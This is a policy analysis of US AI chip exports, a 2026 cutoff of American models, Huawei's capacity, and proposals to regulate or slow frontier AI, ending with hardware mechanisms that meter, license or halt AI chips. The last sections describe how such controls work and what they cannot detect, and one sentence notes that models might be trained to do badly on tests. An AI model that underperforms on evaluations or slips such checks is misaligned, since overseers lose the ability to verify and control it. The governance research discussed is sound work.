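Something similar happened with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate than the military one. It stopped in May 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments still approved development of their own system, Galileo, in 2002. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

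Washington never cut its European allies off from GPS, but they worried that it could, because no promise from one government can fully bind the next. With Fable 5, they have seen an actual cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even harder to believe for AI than for GPS, because AI services belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

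Galileo did not replace GPS, however, and its first services began only in December 2016, more than 14 years after the approval. Phones now commonly use both systems at once. The United States lost the ability to leave Europe without satellite navigation, but Europeans still use GPS. Foreign users of American AI models are likewise more likely to add a second source, using it every day for some tasks and keeping it in reserve for others, than to leave in large numbers.

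The comparison breaks down over how fast the technology moves. A navigation system that places a car within a few meters has done most of its job, and Galileo could catch up with a target that hardly moved. AI models keep improving. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months:

computation needed after t months = original computation × ½^(t ÷ 8)

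The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. If filled with GB300s, one could match GPT-6 Astra's estimated training run in about 109 days, the same as a Qatari cluster of that size. Two years later, with better methods, it could reach Astra's level in about 14 days. But if the largest runs keep growing at the current pace, the biggest run of 2028 would take the same cluster five and a half years. Europe can therefore afford to own AI that is two years behind, but would have to keep building at enormous expense to own the newest.

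A two-year-old model may be good enough for a bank's customer service or a ministry's translations, but not for defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a national model that lags behind the newest ones as "a floor, not parity".

### Whom a second cutoff would reach

Leaving an American model can also be much quicker than leaving GPS, because nobody has to launch a satellite. A company can redirect its software to another model within days if it has prepared for that, and it can keep a downloaded open-weight model, often a Chinese one, in reserve. Customers with ordinary needs can switch most easily, so a second order would matter less to them and most to those who need the very best models, such as security teams looking for flaws in software before attackers do. Anthropic had given the earlier Mythos Preview to 200 institutions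 in 15 countries for that kind of work, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

These are often the users Washington least wants to cut off, since allied power companies and banks use the same software as American ones. An adversary's security service would be a better target, but it has the strongest reasons to avoid depending on an American service, and it can try to get access through false accounts.

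The June order probably used up only a little of this power. It took away two models that had been on the market for three days, left the others running and ended in under three weeks. A long cutoff of every American model would harm foreign users far more and give them far more reason to leave. It would also hurt the developers, whose valuations depend on selling worldwide, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out. Woodward and Rogoyski expect income from foreign sales to make companies reluctant to withdraw their services, though the June order overrode that reluctance within hours.

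Washington could slow the departures by making cutoffs more predictable. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Published criteria, some notice and an exemption for allies would make foreign buyers think they were less likely to lose access. But these measures would also limit what the government can do in an emergency, and Lutnick's letters reserved as much freedom as possible. As long as that is the policy, careful foreign buyers have good reason to keep paying for a backup.

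## Whether exports win more influence than they give away

A government that keeps a backup model still needs chips to run it, and supporters of exports want those chips to be American, whoever built the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that the administration wanted the whole world "running on an American artificial intelligence stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models, according to Chavez's study for CSET.

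Supporters of exports expect foreign buyers to become dependent on American technology, which would give Washington influence over them. They add that Huawei will take any market American companies leave, that foreign sales pay for research, and that Gulf money and electricity can relieve shortages in the United States. The evidence is strongest for dependence among buyers who want to train large models, and weak for the claim that Huawei could have supplied the Gulf instead.

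### How hard it is to leave Nvidia

Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that computing infrastructure is "physical and sticky", so buyers are less likely to abandon it. Switching is difficult largely because of software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is years behind, according to Epoch AI. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

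An early version of the dependence argument concerned China. An article published by CNAS (2023) called the October 2022 chip controls a mistake because they gave up long-term leverage over Chinese AI. It argued that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips and withhold them only when necessary.

But China is already preparing to do without American chips. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Beijing pushed for self-reliance. Keeping China dependent would also mean selling it the chips it lacks. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia's H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, which Washington had earlier approved for China.

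A Gulf buyer's cost of switching depends on what the chips are for. Suppose QAI had 100,000 GB300s, worth about $4 billion at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, and wanted to replace them with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI assumes each 950DT costs $20,000.

| What QAI wants to match | Ascend 950DTs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed on 8-bit numbers, which matters most for training | 500,000 | $10 billion |
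| Memory bandwidth, which often matters most for running models | 200,000 | $4 billion |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so QAI could not buy enough to replace its training cluster at any price. Replacing a cluster that only runs models would cost about as much as the Nvidia chips did, not counting the extra software work. Huawei has also raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026), so the cost may be higher.

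DeepSeek, too, still trains largely on Nvidia chips, but it plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Buyers thus depend heavily on Nvidia for training but much less for serving users, and most buyers only want to serve users.

### Gulf ties with China

A country that uses only Nvidia chips may still keep close ties with China. Egan noted that China is the largest trading partner of both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Two months after the Gulf agreements of May 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that Huawei was offering Ascend chips in both countries. The Emiratis had shown no interest, but one person familiar with the Saudi data authority's talks said they were advanced.

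A state-backed Saudi AI fund offered to give up Chinese technology if Washington asked. The Saudi government nevertheless continued its long-standing AI work with Huawei, according to The Exchange Asia.

The UAE is also spreading its investments. Its state-backed AI investor, MGX, recently put more money into a Paris data center whose main customer is the French developer Mistral. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) interprets this as an effort to keep options outside both the American and Chinese systems.

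G42 gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips, so the prospect of a sale can change what a buyer installs. There is much less evidence that it changes a government's wider relations with China.

### What Huawei can supply

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued in 2025 that the Gulf states would choose either American or Chinese technology, and that refusing them American chips would push them toward China. The Chinese news site Guancha quoted him as saying, in response to people who thought Chinese exports were years away, that Chinese companies were reportedly already offering chips abroad.

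Offering chips is easier than delivering them. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Computing power made in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

The Gulf approvals that specify a number of chips allow up to 370,000. If the buyers chose GB300s, those would equal about 936,000 H100s, more than everything Huawei will make in 2026. The approvals run through 2028, and matching that supply over the same period would take roughly a third of Huawei's production each year, so its Chinese customers would have to wait.

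Those customers already want more than Huawei can make. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) described Huawei's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". DeepSeek's 160,000 chips alone would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

The main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei Ascend chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory makers expand very quickly, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

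Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 may even overestimate Huawei. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported an internal target of up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. An Ascend 950 contains two dies, so that would be enough for about 800,000 of those chips.

### The Egyptian bid

Huawei's exports are smaller still. In August 2026 it bid to supply the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips. If Egypt accepts, this would be the first publicly confirmed export of these chips, according to Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026). Each chip is half as fast as an H100, so together they would provide about as much computing power as 400 GB300s, while G42 received permission to buy 87 times that many GB300s.

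Washington responded to Huawei's bid in Egypt by exploring a rival offer with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. It can also speed up approval of American chips for Egypt, which have needed a license since 2023. It can threaten buyers too, as in May 2025, when the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules. Malaysia announced a national AI system on Huawei chips that year but distanced itself from the project after the White House raised concerns, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*.

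Sacks's argument is strong for a buyer like Egypt, which wants a couple of thousand chips and could get them from Huawei. It supports approving modest clusters quickly. It does little to justify 300,000 chips for Qatar, because Huawei can't make a comparable offer.

Some critics blame the controls for Huawei's rise. The Washington Examiner's *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch* (2026) argues that the controls pushed China to invest far more in its own companies. James Lewis of CEPA likewise expects chip controls to leave China with a stronger AI and chip industry.

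Epoch AI partly agrees. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its software. But the same controls keep Huawei from getting the best manufacturing machines and memory. So far, the controls have increased China's desire to replace Nvidia more than its ability to.

### Revenue for research

American chip companies argue that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps them ahead. At $40,000 each, the 370,000 chips approved for the Gulf would bring in about $15 billion over the three years to the end of 2028. That is only about 6 percent of what Nvidia's 2026 production alone would earn at the same price.

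Nvidia may lose even less than that if Washington refuses a sale. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else, so a refusal mainly changes who gets them. Exports will add more to its research budget once supply catches up with demand and Nvidia has to look for customers.

The larger commercial loss is in China. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese market for AI computing could reach 646 billion yuan, or more than $90 billion, by 2030. The revenue argument for exports is therefore strongest for China, but so are the security objections.

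In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China two weaker chips, the H20 and MI308, if they gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Chavez warned that such arrangements weaken American leverage because they make the transfer of advanced technology a normal transaction with little oversight.

### Investment promised and money spent

SemiAnalysis argued for the Gulf deals on financial grounds in May 2025. It said that new data centers had become too expensive for even the richest American companies to fund alone, and that higher interest rates could put smaller cloud companies out of business. Gulf funds can borrow and invest more cheaply, and are more willing to take risks. SemiAnalysis expected their commitments to total nearly a trillion dollars, including some for data centers in the United States.

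Promises on that scale are easier to find than records of spending. In the table, "no figure" again means that evidence is missing.

| Announcement in 2025 | Sum promised | Evidence of spending |
|---|---|---|
| UAE investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Core42 has about 100 megawatts of US data center capacity; MGX has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Saudi-US economic package | $600 billion, including $20 billion from the Saudi company DataVolt for US data centers | No figure |
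| Humain's planned AMD systems | About $10 billion over five years | No figure |
| Humain's planned Nvidia systems | 500 megawatts over five years | Some Blackwell chips arrived in December 2025 |

According to SemiAnalysis, Oracle, Google and other American companies also promised to put roughly $60 billion into Saudi projects, three times what DataVolt would invest in the United States.

BIS wrote in July 2026 that the UAE had committed to match its data center growth with investment in American AI infrastructure. Core42's 100 megawatts at sites in Texas, New York and Minnesota are a fifth of what the UAE expects to have running in Abu Dhabi by the end of this year. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department approved G42's first chips only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its pledges, so officials also seem to have doubted that it would.

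Freifeld reported that BIS also valued the UAE's existing direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The UAE made that investment before the July rule, so it should not count as payment for the rule.

### Electricity and chips for American buyers

Supporters also see the Gulf as a way around America's electricity shortage. In May 2025 SemiAnalysis thought US power grids were reaching their limits, and Egan said the American buildout was starting to stall. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued that the United States had to add capacity abroad to stay ahead of China.

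The stall did not last, and the US share of the world's computing power is growing. CNAS now considers chip production the main limit on construction, and electricity in Abu Dhabi does not help an American developer that cannot get chips.

The Gulf's advantage in building speed was also small. Just Security's contributors estimate that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the Iran war, compared with two years in the United States. They estimate that building in the United States now earns more, assuming the war adds six months in the UAE, raises construction costs (excluding computers) by 10 percent, and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, so the danger has not passed.

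If chips are the bottleneck, critics can reasonably worry that exports leave fewer for American buyers. SemiAnalysis rejected this concern in 2025 because it expected American companies to use most of the Gulf's chips. The approvals so far support that view. Of the 370,000 chips approved, 170,000 are for Gulf companies. Those 170,000 are less than 3 percent of Nvidia's production in 2026 and a much smaller share of three years' production.

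The UAE exemption is a bigger uncertainty because it sets no limit on the number of chips. Just Security suggests that G42 could now buy millions. One million GB300s would be about a sixth of the number Nvidia makes this year, and American developers would certainly notice having fewer chips available. But G42 has shown no sign that it could use that many soon. Before the July rule, it had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

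### The UAE's reward for help against Iran

The US can also trade chips for help that has nothing to do with AI. When BIS relaxed its rules for the UAE in July 2026, it gave the country's "key role" in the US-Israeli strikes on Iran as one reason. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. Once the strikes began, they went directly to the White House and cited India, which gained better trade terms after it became a major US defense partner in 2016.

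The UAE took risks in the war, and rewarding it may encourage other governments to help next time. But military help is weak evidence that a country can protect advanced technology. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said being a great partner on Iran did not prove that the UAE could "keep a data center secure".

Just Security is more critical. It found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. It also warned that the July rule ended the limits on Chinese remote access in the UAE's earlier licenses. The November rule has since restored a limit for large data centers, though smaller rentals remain possible.

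Another weakness of the upgrade as a bargain is that it rewarded the UAE for help already given, and the United States cannot offer the same thing twice. Washington still has some leverage because G42's permission expires in April 2027. Just Security expects Israel and Saudi Arabia to ask for similar treatment. Each new exemption would make the next refusal harder to explain to an ally.

### The dispute over MGX

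In one sentence of the July rule, BIS also promises to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule corrupt because of MGX's dealings with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), investors tied to the UAE bought 49 percent of World Liberty for a reported $500 million days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. MGX later invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value of one dollar.

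*How the Trump family is poised to profit* (Schwartz and Weiss, 2025) describes the family's financial stake in the Binance deal. An issuer can invest the dollars it receives for its tokens and keep the interest. At an illustrative rate of 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens remained in use.

In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, Warren (2026) wrote that Trump had made $263 million from the sale of the World Liberty stake. She called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to testify. Other Senate Democrats joined her in asking for hearings on whether the investments had influenced decisions about chips and arms.

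The Commerce Department attributed the upgrade to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including in the Iran war. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. CNBC noted that the rule contains no evidence that the World Liberty dealings influenced the decision, but officials would be unlikely to record such a motive in a published regulation. Testimony or internal documents would be better evidence either way.

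The dispute matters for American influence even if nobody did anything wrong. Just Security expects political scrutiny of the Gulf deals to grow, and a future administration could reverse an upgrade it considers tainted. If Emirati leaders think their access depends on who is president, they have more reason to buy quickly and less reason to make lasting concessions.

### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

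The administration also wants a broader agreement than separate deals. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Israel, the UAE and Qatar, signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of the US-led supply chain alliance Pax Silica. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the signers agreed on a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive. They also proposed five working groups, on subjects such as policy and supply chains.

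Eight days later, the Commerce Department announced its agreement to send Qatar up to 300,000 chips. The timing suggests an exchange but does not prove one. For now, the declaration mostly commits its signers to further talks, but if the working groups produce common rules for screening customers, other governments could do some of the enforcement that BIS lacks the staff for.

The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025. In it, he told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, networks, models, security and applications. The government promised to help the groups it selected with loans and other financing, but those groups still have to comply with export controls.

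A complete package gives the US more influence than the same number of chips sold alone, because the buyer relies on American companies for more than hardware and an American cloud operator can see how customers use the system. But governments that saw Washington cut off two models in June may prefer to buy the chips and choose their own models. Chavez warns that without continuing leverage and oversight, such deals could be "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

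### The satellite controls of 1999

People who fear that export controls will make American companies lose their markets often cite commercial satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Engineers from American companies helped investigate the failure without US government approval, and members of Congress feared that this had improved China's missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of weapons that the State Department controls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), effective March 1999.

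The US share of satellite manufacturing then fell. The table compares three estimates from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000), Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) and Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020).

| Estimate by | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite Industry Association | 75% | 45% by December 2000 |
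| CSIS | 83% on average | 50% by 2006 |
| US Air Force and Commerce Department | 63% in 1996–1998 | 41% in 2002–2005 |

Some satellite customers did leave US suppliers because of the export rules, known as ITAR. The Space Review reports that in 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat chose the European manufacturer Astrium over Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared that the rules would delay delivery. Canada's Telesat also ordered from Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. The French company Alcatel advertised "ITAR-free" satellites from 2002.

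The cost is harder to establish. American space companies reported in a government survey that they lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of licensing problems. The Aerospace Industries Association, which wanted looser rules, estimated that satellite makers lost $20.8 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*, or more than three times as much per year.

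Hoffner gives good reasons to doubt that the controls caused most of the fall in market share. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order, so figures for the first years after the change largely reflect earlier sales. The end of the dot-com boom also bankrupted several American satellite companies. The State Department also blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

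The share also recovered while the controls were still in force. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, told Via Satellite (2011) that the market share was "permanently lost". Hoffner found that it stood at 69 percent in 2013, and the controls did not ease until 2014. By then, Alcatel's successor had stopped selling its "ITAR-free" satellites. Its best-selling model turned out to contain American parts that had needed a license.

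Lewis sees satellites as a clear case of self-inflicted damage and emphasizes effects that the total share can hide. The European Union subsidized its own makers of satellite parts, and smaller American suppliers left the business. He also cites Turkey, which built its own drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones, and now competes with American manufacturers. Turkey is the better precedent for his argument, because its drone industry outlasted the refusal that helped create it.

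Whether AI chips follow either precedent depends on what other suppliers can offer. Arabsat could immediately buy a comparable satellite from Astrium, but Qatar cannot get 300,000 comparable chips from Huawei. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes from the satellite case that controls can delay a rival but not stop it permanently. They work best when a few places dominate production, and they weaken as the technology becomes common. AI chip production is highly concentrated, so the United States is less likely to lose the market by refusing a sale now than it will be if Huawei solves its memory problem.

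### What the benefits do for the five powers

The benefits of exporting strengthen different powers over AI, and most do so only under certain conditions.

| Benefit | Power it strengthens | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on American chips | Cutting off access | The buyer still needs more chips, especially for training |
| Keeping Huawei out of a market | Setting terms of use and seeing what users do | License terms or an American operator provide for both |
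| Revenue for research | Deciding who can train advanced models | Exports add to total sales and help keep American chips ahead |
| Gulf money and electricity | Deciding who can train advanced models | American developers get to use the added computing power |
| Pax Silica | Setting terms of use, and possibly limits on development | Members agree on rules and enforce them |
| The UAE's help against Iran | None directly | |

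The UAE's help in the last row may have saved American lives or shortened the war, and a president can reasonably trade chips for that. But such a trade gives up influence over AI to gain something else, so it cannot support the claim that exports increase that influence.

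## What exports do to the power to regulate or slow AI development

A government that wants AI developers to test their models or slow down must be able to give orders to whoever runs the chips. The United States could do this today for most frontier AI development, because American companies made the seven models with the highest estimated training compute and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

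A government can send inspectors into data centers on its territory, and its courts can give orders to the people in charge of data centers that its companies own. The United States therefore has both powers over a cluster that Google owns in Ohio and neither over one that QAI owns in Doha, although US export rules still cover the chips in Doha.

Congress could write a safety law to cover data centers in the United States or to cover American companies. A developer could escape the first kind of law by training in Abu Dhabi. A law covering American companies would still apply to them there, but Congress would have to say so clearly, because US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country.

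### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was improving faster than developers could make it safe, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. Two months later he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five parts, which Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* describes:

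- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start to train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside companies would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
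- Models that passed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether and wants the United States to keep its export controls on China. He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors.

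Anthropic has begun a shorter version of the wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was unsatisfied with progress on safety and security, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

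A wait costs a developer less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep working with the previous model:

research time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)

The speedup is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If it is 1.5, an illustrative figure, a 90-day wait sets a developer back 30 days and a 60-day wait sets it back 20. The 14-day wait Anthropic offered sets it back less than five. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. But Amodei notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that lost 30 days with every new model while its rivals lost none would soon fall behind. He therefore wants a law that applies to all of them.

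No such law exists. Leicht and Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that President Trump had shown no interest in slowing development. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Whom the measures would reach

The table shows what US law could do if Congress adopted the main proposals. "Foreign holder of weights" means someone abroad who already has a copy of an American model.

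| Measure | US company's cluster abroad | Foreign company's cluster of US chips | Foreign holder of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes, if the law covers foreign sites | As a condition of a chip license or of selling the model in the United States | Only before the American developer hands over the weights |
| Evaluators on site | Yes, if the host state admits them | By agreement with the company and the host state | No |
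| Blocking a training run | Yes | Washington can forbid it, but has to rely on the host state or on withholding chips | No, unless the holder needs more US chips |
| Waiting before a model helps build the next | Yes, but evaluators have to see what the model is doing | As a license condition that is hard to check | No |

The US government already regulates what Americans do abroad. Since 2022, for example, BIS has required them to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, wherever they do the work. Congress could likewise order OpenAI not to start a training run in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI's managers in San Francisco would face the penalties if the company disobeyed. Exporting chips to a cluster that an American company runs therefore only slightly reduces the US government's power to regulate, provided the host state cooperates.

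A foreign company's cluster is harder to regulate. BIS could make its next license for QAI conditional on outside testing of any model above a certain size. It already attaches conditions about trained weights to H200 sales to Chinese cloud companies. However, export law exists to protect national security and foreign policy, so BIS would have to justify a safety condition on those grounds. It also needs an occasion to impose the condition, such as a license application. BIS still has that opportunity with Qatar, which is waiting for its chips. But approved companies in the UAE no longer apply for each shipment, so BIS would have to change their exemption.

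Congress could also influence foreign developers that want American customers by requiring tests before anyone sells a frontier model in the United States. The European Union's AI Act works this way. A testing requirement for sales would not affect a model that a foreign government trains only for its own use.

The simplest solution would be for the host state to pass the same law. Parekh reports that Amodei intends the principles for other countries too. The UAE and Qatar might pass such a law in return for more chips, but their own officials would decide how strictly to apply it to state-backed companies.

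The wait does much less to slow AI development once someone abroad holds the weights. Suppose an American developer sold a foreign government a copy of its newest model in the first week of a 90-day wait. The developer could not use the model to improve its successor until the wait ended, but the foreign government's researchers could start that day. A law requiring the wait would therefore also need to bar export of the weights until the wait ended. BIS deleted its only standing control on weights in November.

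### Why more developers make an agreement harder

According to Leicht and Singer, a slowdown would require developers to agree on what counts as slowing down, someone to check that they do it, and the government to make sure that nobody defects. Leicht warns that even one major developer outside the agreement would leave "almost as much risk" as before.

The effect of numbers is easy to calculate if each developer decides independently:

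chance that everyone complies = (chance that one developer complies)^number of developers

If each developer in an agreement independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance that all comply is 77 percent with five developers and 60 percent with ten. Real decisions are not independent, because when one developer leaves, the others have more reason to follow. An agreement among ten could therefore be more fragile than these figures suggest.

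The nationality of AI developers matters as much as their number. A sixth American developer would be one more company for the same regulators to inspect, but regulating or slowing an Emirati developer would require the consent of its government, which could ask for something in return. Exports that only add customers or American-run capacity add neither a developer to inspect nor a government that has to consent.

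A newcomer also has a particular reason to refuse an agreement to slow down. A slowdown keeps a country that has just spent billions of dollars on a cluster behind the leaders. If the country ignores the agreement, it can catch up while the leaders wait.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, considered when major powers would keep an agreement anyway. In a simplified version of their reasoning, a state gains by cheating when:

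chance of winning the race × value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe > 1

The 1 is the value of keeping the agreement. Losing the race and a catastrophe both count as zero. With a 75 percent chance of winning, a victory worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the left side is 1.01, almost exactly the break-even point. Petrie and colleagues give roughly these numbers as the limits within which an agreement would probably hold.

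Unmonitored chips raise the first term, because a state can do more before anyone notices. With 100,000 chips, Qatar's chance of winning would be far below 75 percent. China might get much closer to 75 percent with several times that number, so chips that reach China without approval threaten an agreement more than the chips Washington has approved for the Gulf.

### Spreading capability as protection against dominance

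Some people think it is good if Washington cannot control AI development alone. A country with far better AI than everyone else could use it to dominate them, and nobody could stop that country from abandoning its own safety rules. Petrie and colleagues warn that rivals who saw such a lead coming might attack to prevent it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts Amodei's case for a large American lead. He asks how China would react to such a lead, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. The June shutdown gives this view some support, because allies who had only network access to Fable 5 had no say when they lost it.

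But the argument supports some exports much better than others. A country that fears American dominance mainly needs a model that Washington cannot switch off, and a modest cluster of its own is enough for that. Such a cluster would protect Egypt or Qatar without making either one another country that every agreement on training must include.

Clusters of the size approved so far would do little to balance American power either. QAI's 100,000 GB300s would equal about a fifth of the compute Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. A country would need exports many times larger to counterbalance the United States, and exports that large are the most likely to create a developer that can also cause a catastrophe. Whether to accept that risk depends on whether a single country with unchecked power seems more dangerous than many developers racing each other.

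### Chips that stop without a license

Washington would not have to choose between refusing chips and losing control of them if it could build limits into the hardware. The simplest version is a license that expires. Ansari describes a design that Petrie proposed, in which many small circuits spread across the chip each check the license. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer permanently stores the license issuer's public key on the chip. The key lets the chip recognize the issuer's signature but not forge it.
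2. The chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that the operator has kept to its terms. If so, it signs a license containing that number and an allowance of computation.
4. The operator loads the license. The chip checks the signature and the number, so an old license or one meant for another chip will not work.
5. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it runs. When nothing is left, it stops until a new license arrives.

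Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the issuer. Each circuit would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use fewer than 400 million, or less than half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

This would allow Washington to stop chips that had already been delivered, which it cannot do now, by not renewing their licenses.

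How quickly that works depends on how long each license lasts. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update every three months, for example. In that time, 100,000 GB300s running at 40 percent of peak speed could complete seven training runs of 10^26 operations, though not quite one of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size. A weekly license would cover only about 6 × 10^25 operations, but the operator would face a possible shutdown 52 times a year.

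### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An expiring license stops every kind of work. Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective system, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. It adds a "guarantee processor" and seals it in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and its memory.

All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which records what the chip does and signs the record. Processors in different enclosures exchange these records and add them up, so the operator of a cluster of thousands of chips can prove that a training run used fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the model or its data. If someone opens an enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

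A buyer and seller could use the system only for proof, or they could also load rules into the guarantee processor, which would then not run anything that broke them. Depending on the design, either the owner alone could change the rules or a group of states would have to approve each change.

Some of Amodei's measures would suit such a system. The processor could run an agreed test during training, report the score without revealing the weights, and halt the run if the score passed a threshold. It could also encrypt a finished model so that the model worked only on approved devices with its safeguards in place. A foreign government could then run an American model privately and without fear of a sudden cutoff, but could not alter it.

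The waiting period would be much harder to enforce. Petrie and colleagues admit that a chip can only distinguish uses that differ as computations. It cannot detect whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. A model that writes code for a better AI does much the same arithmetic as one that writes code for a bank. Developers might also train a model to do badly on tests, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule that out.

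### What is ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. The table combines some of those ratings with the state of flexHEGs.

| Mechanism | What it can do | State |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying work from power and network data | Recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests | Usable with cooperative operators; unproven against deliberate disguise |
| Monitoring electricity | Finds large clusters | Usable, but cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation |
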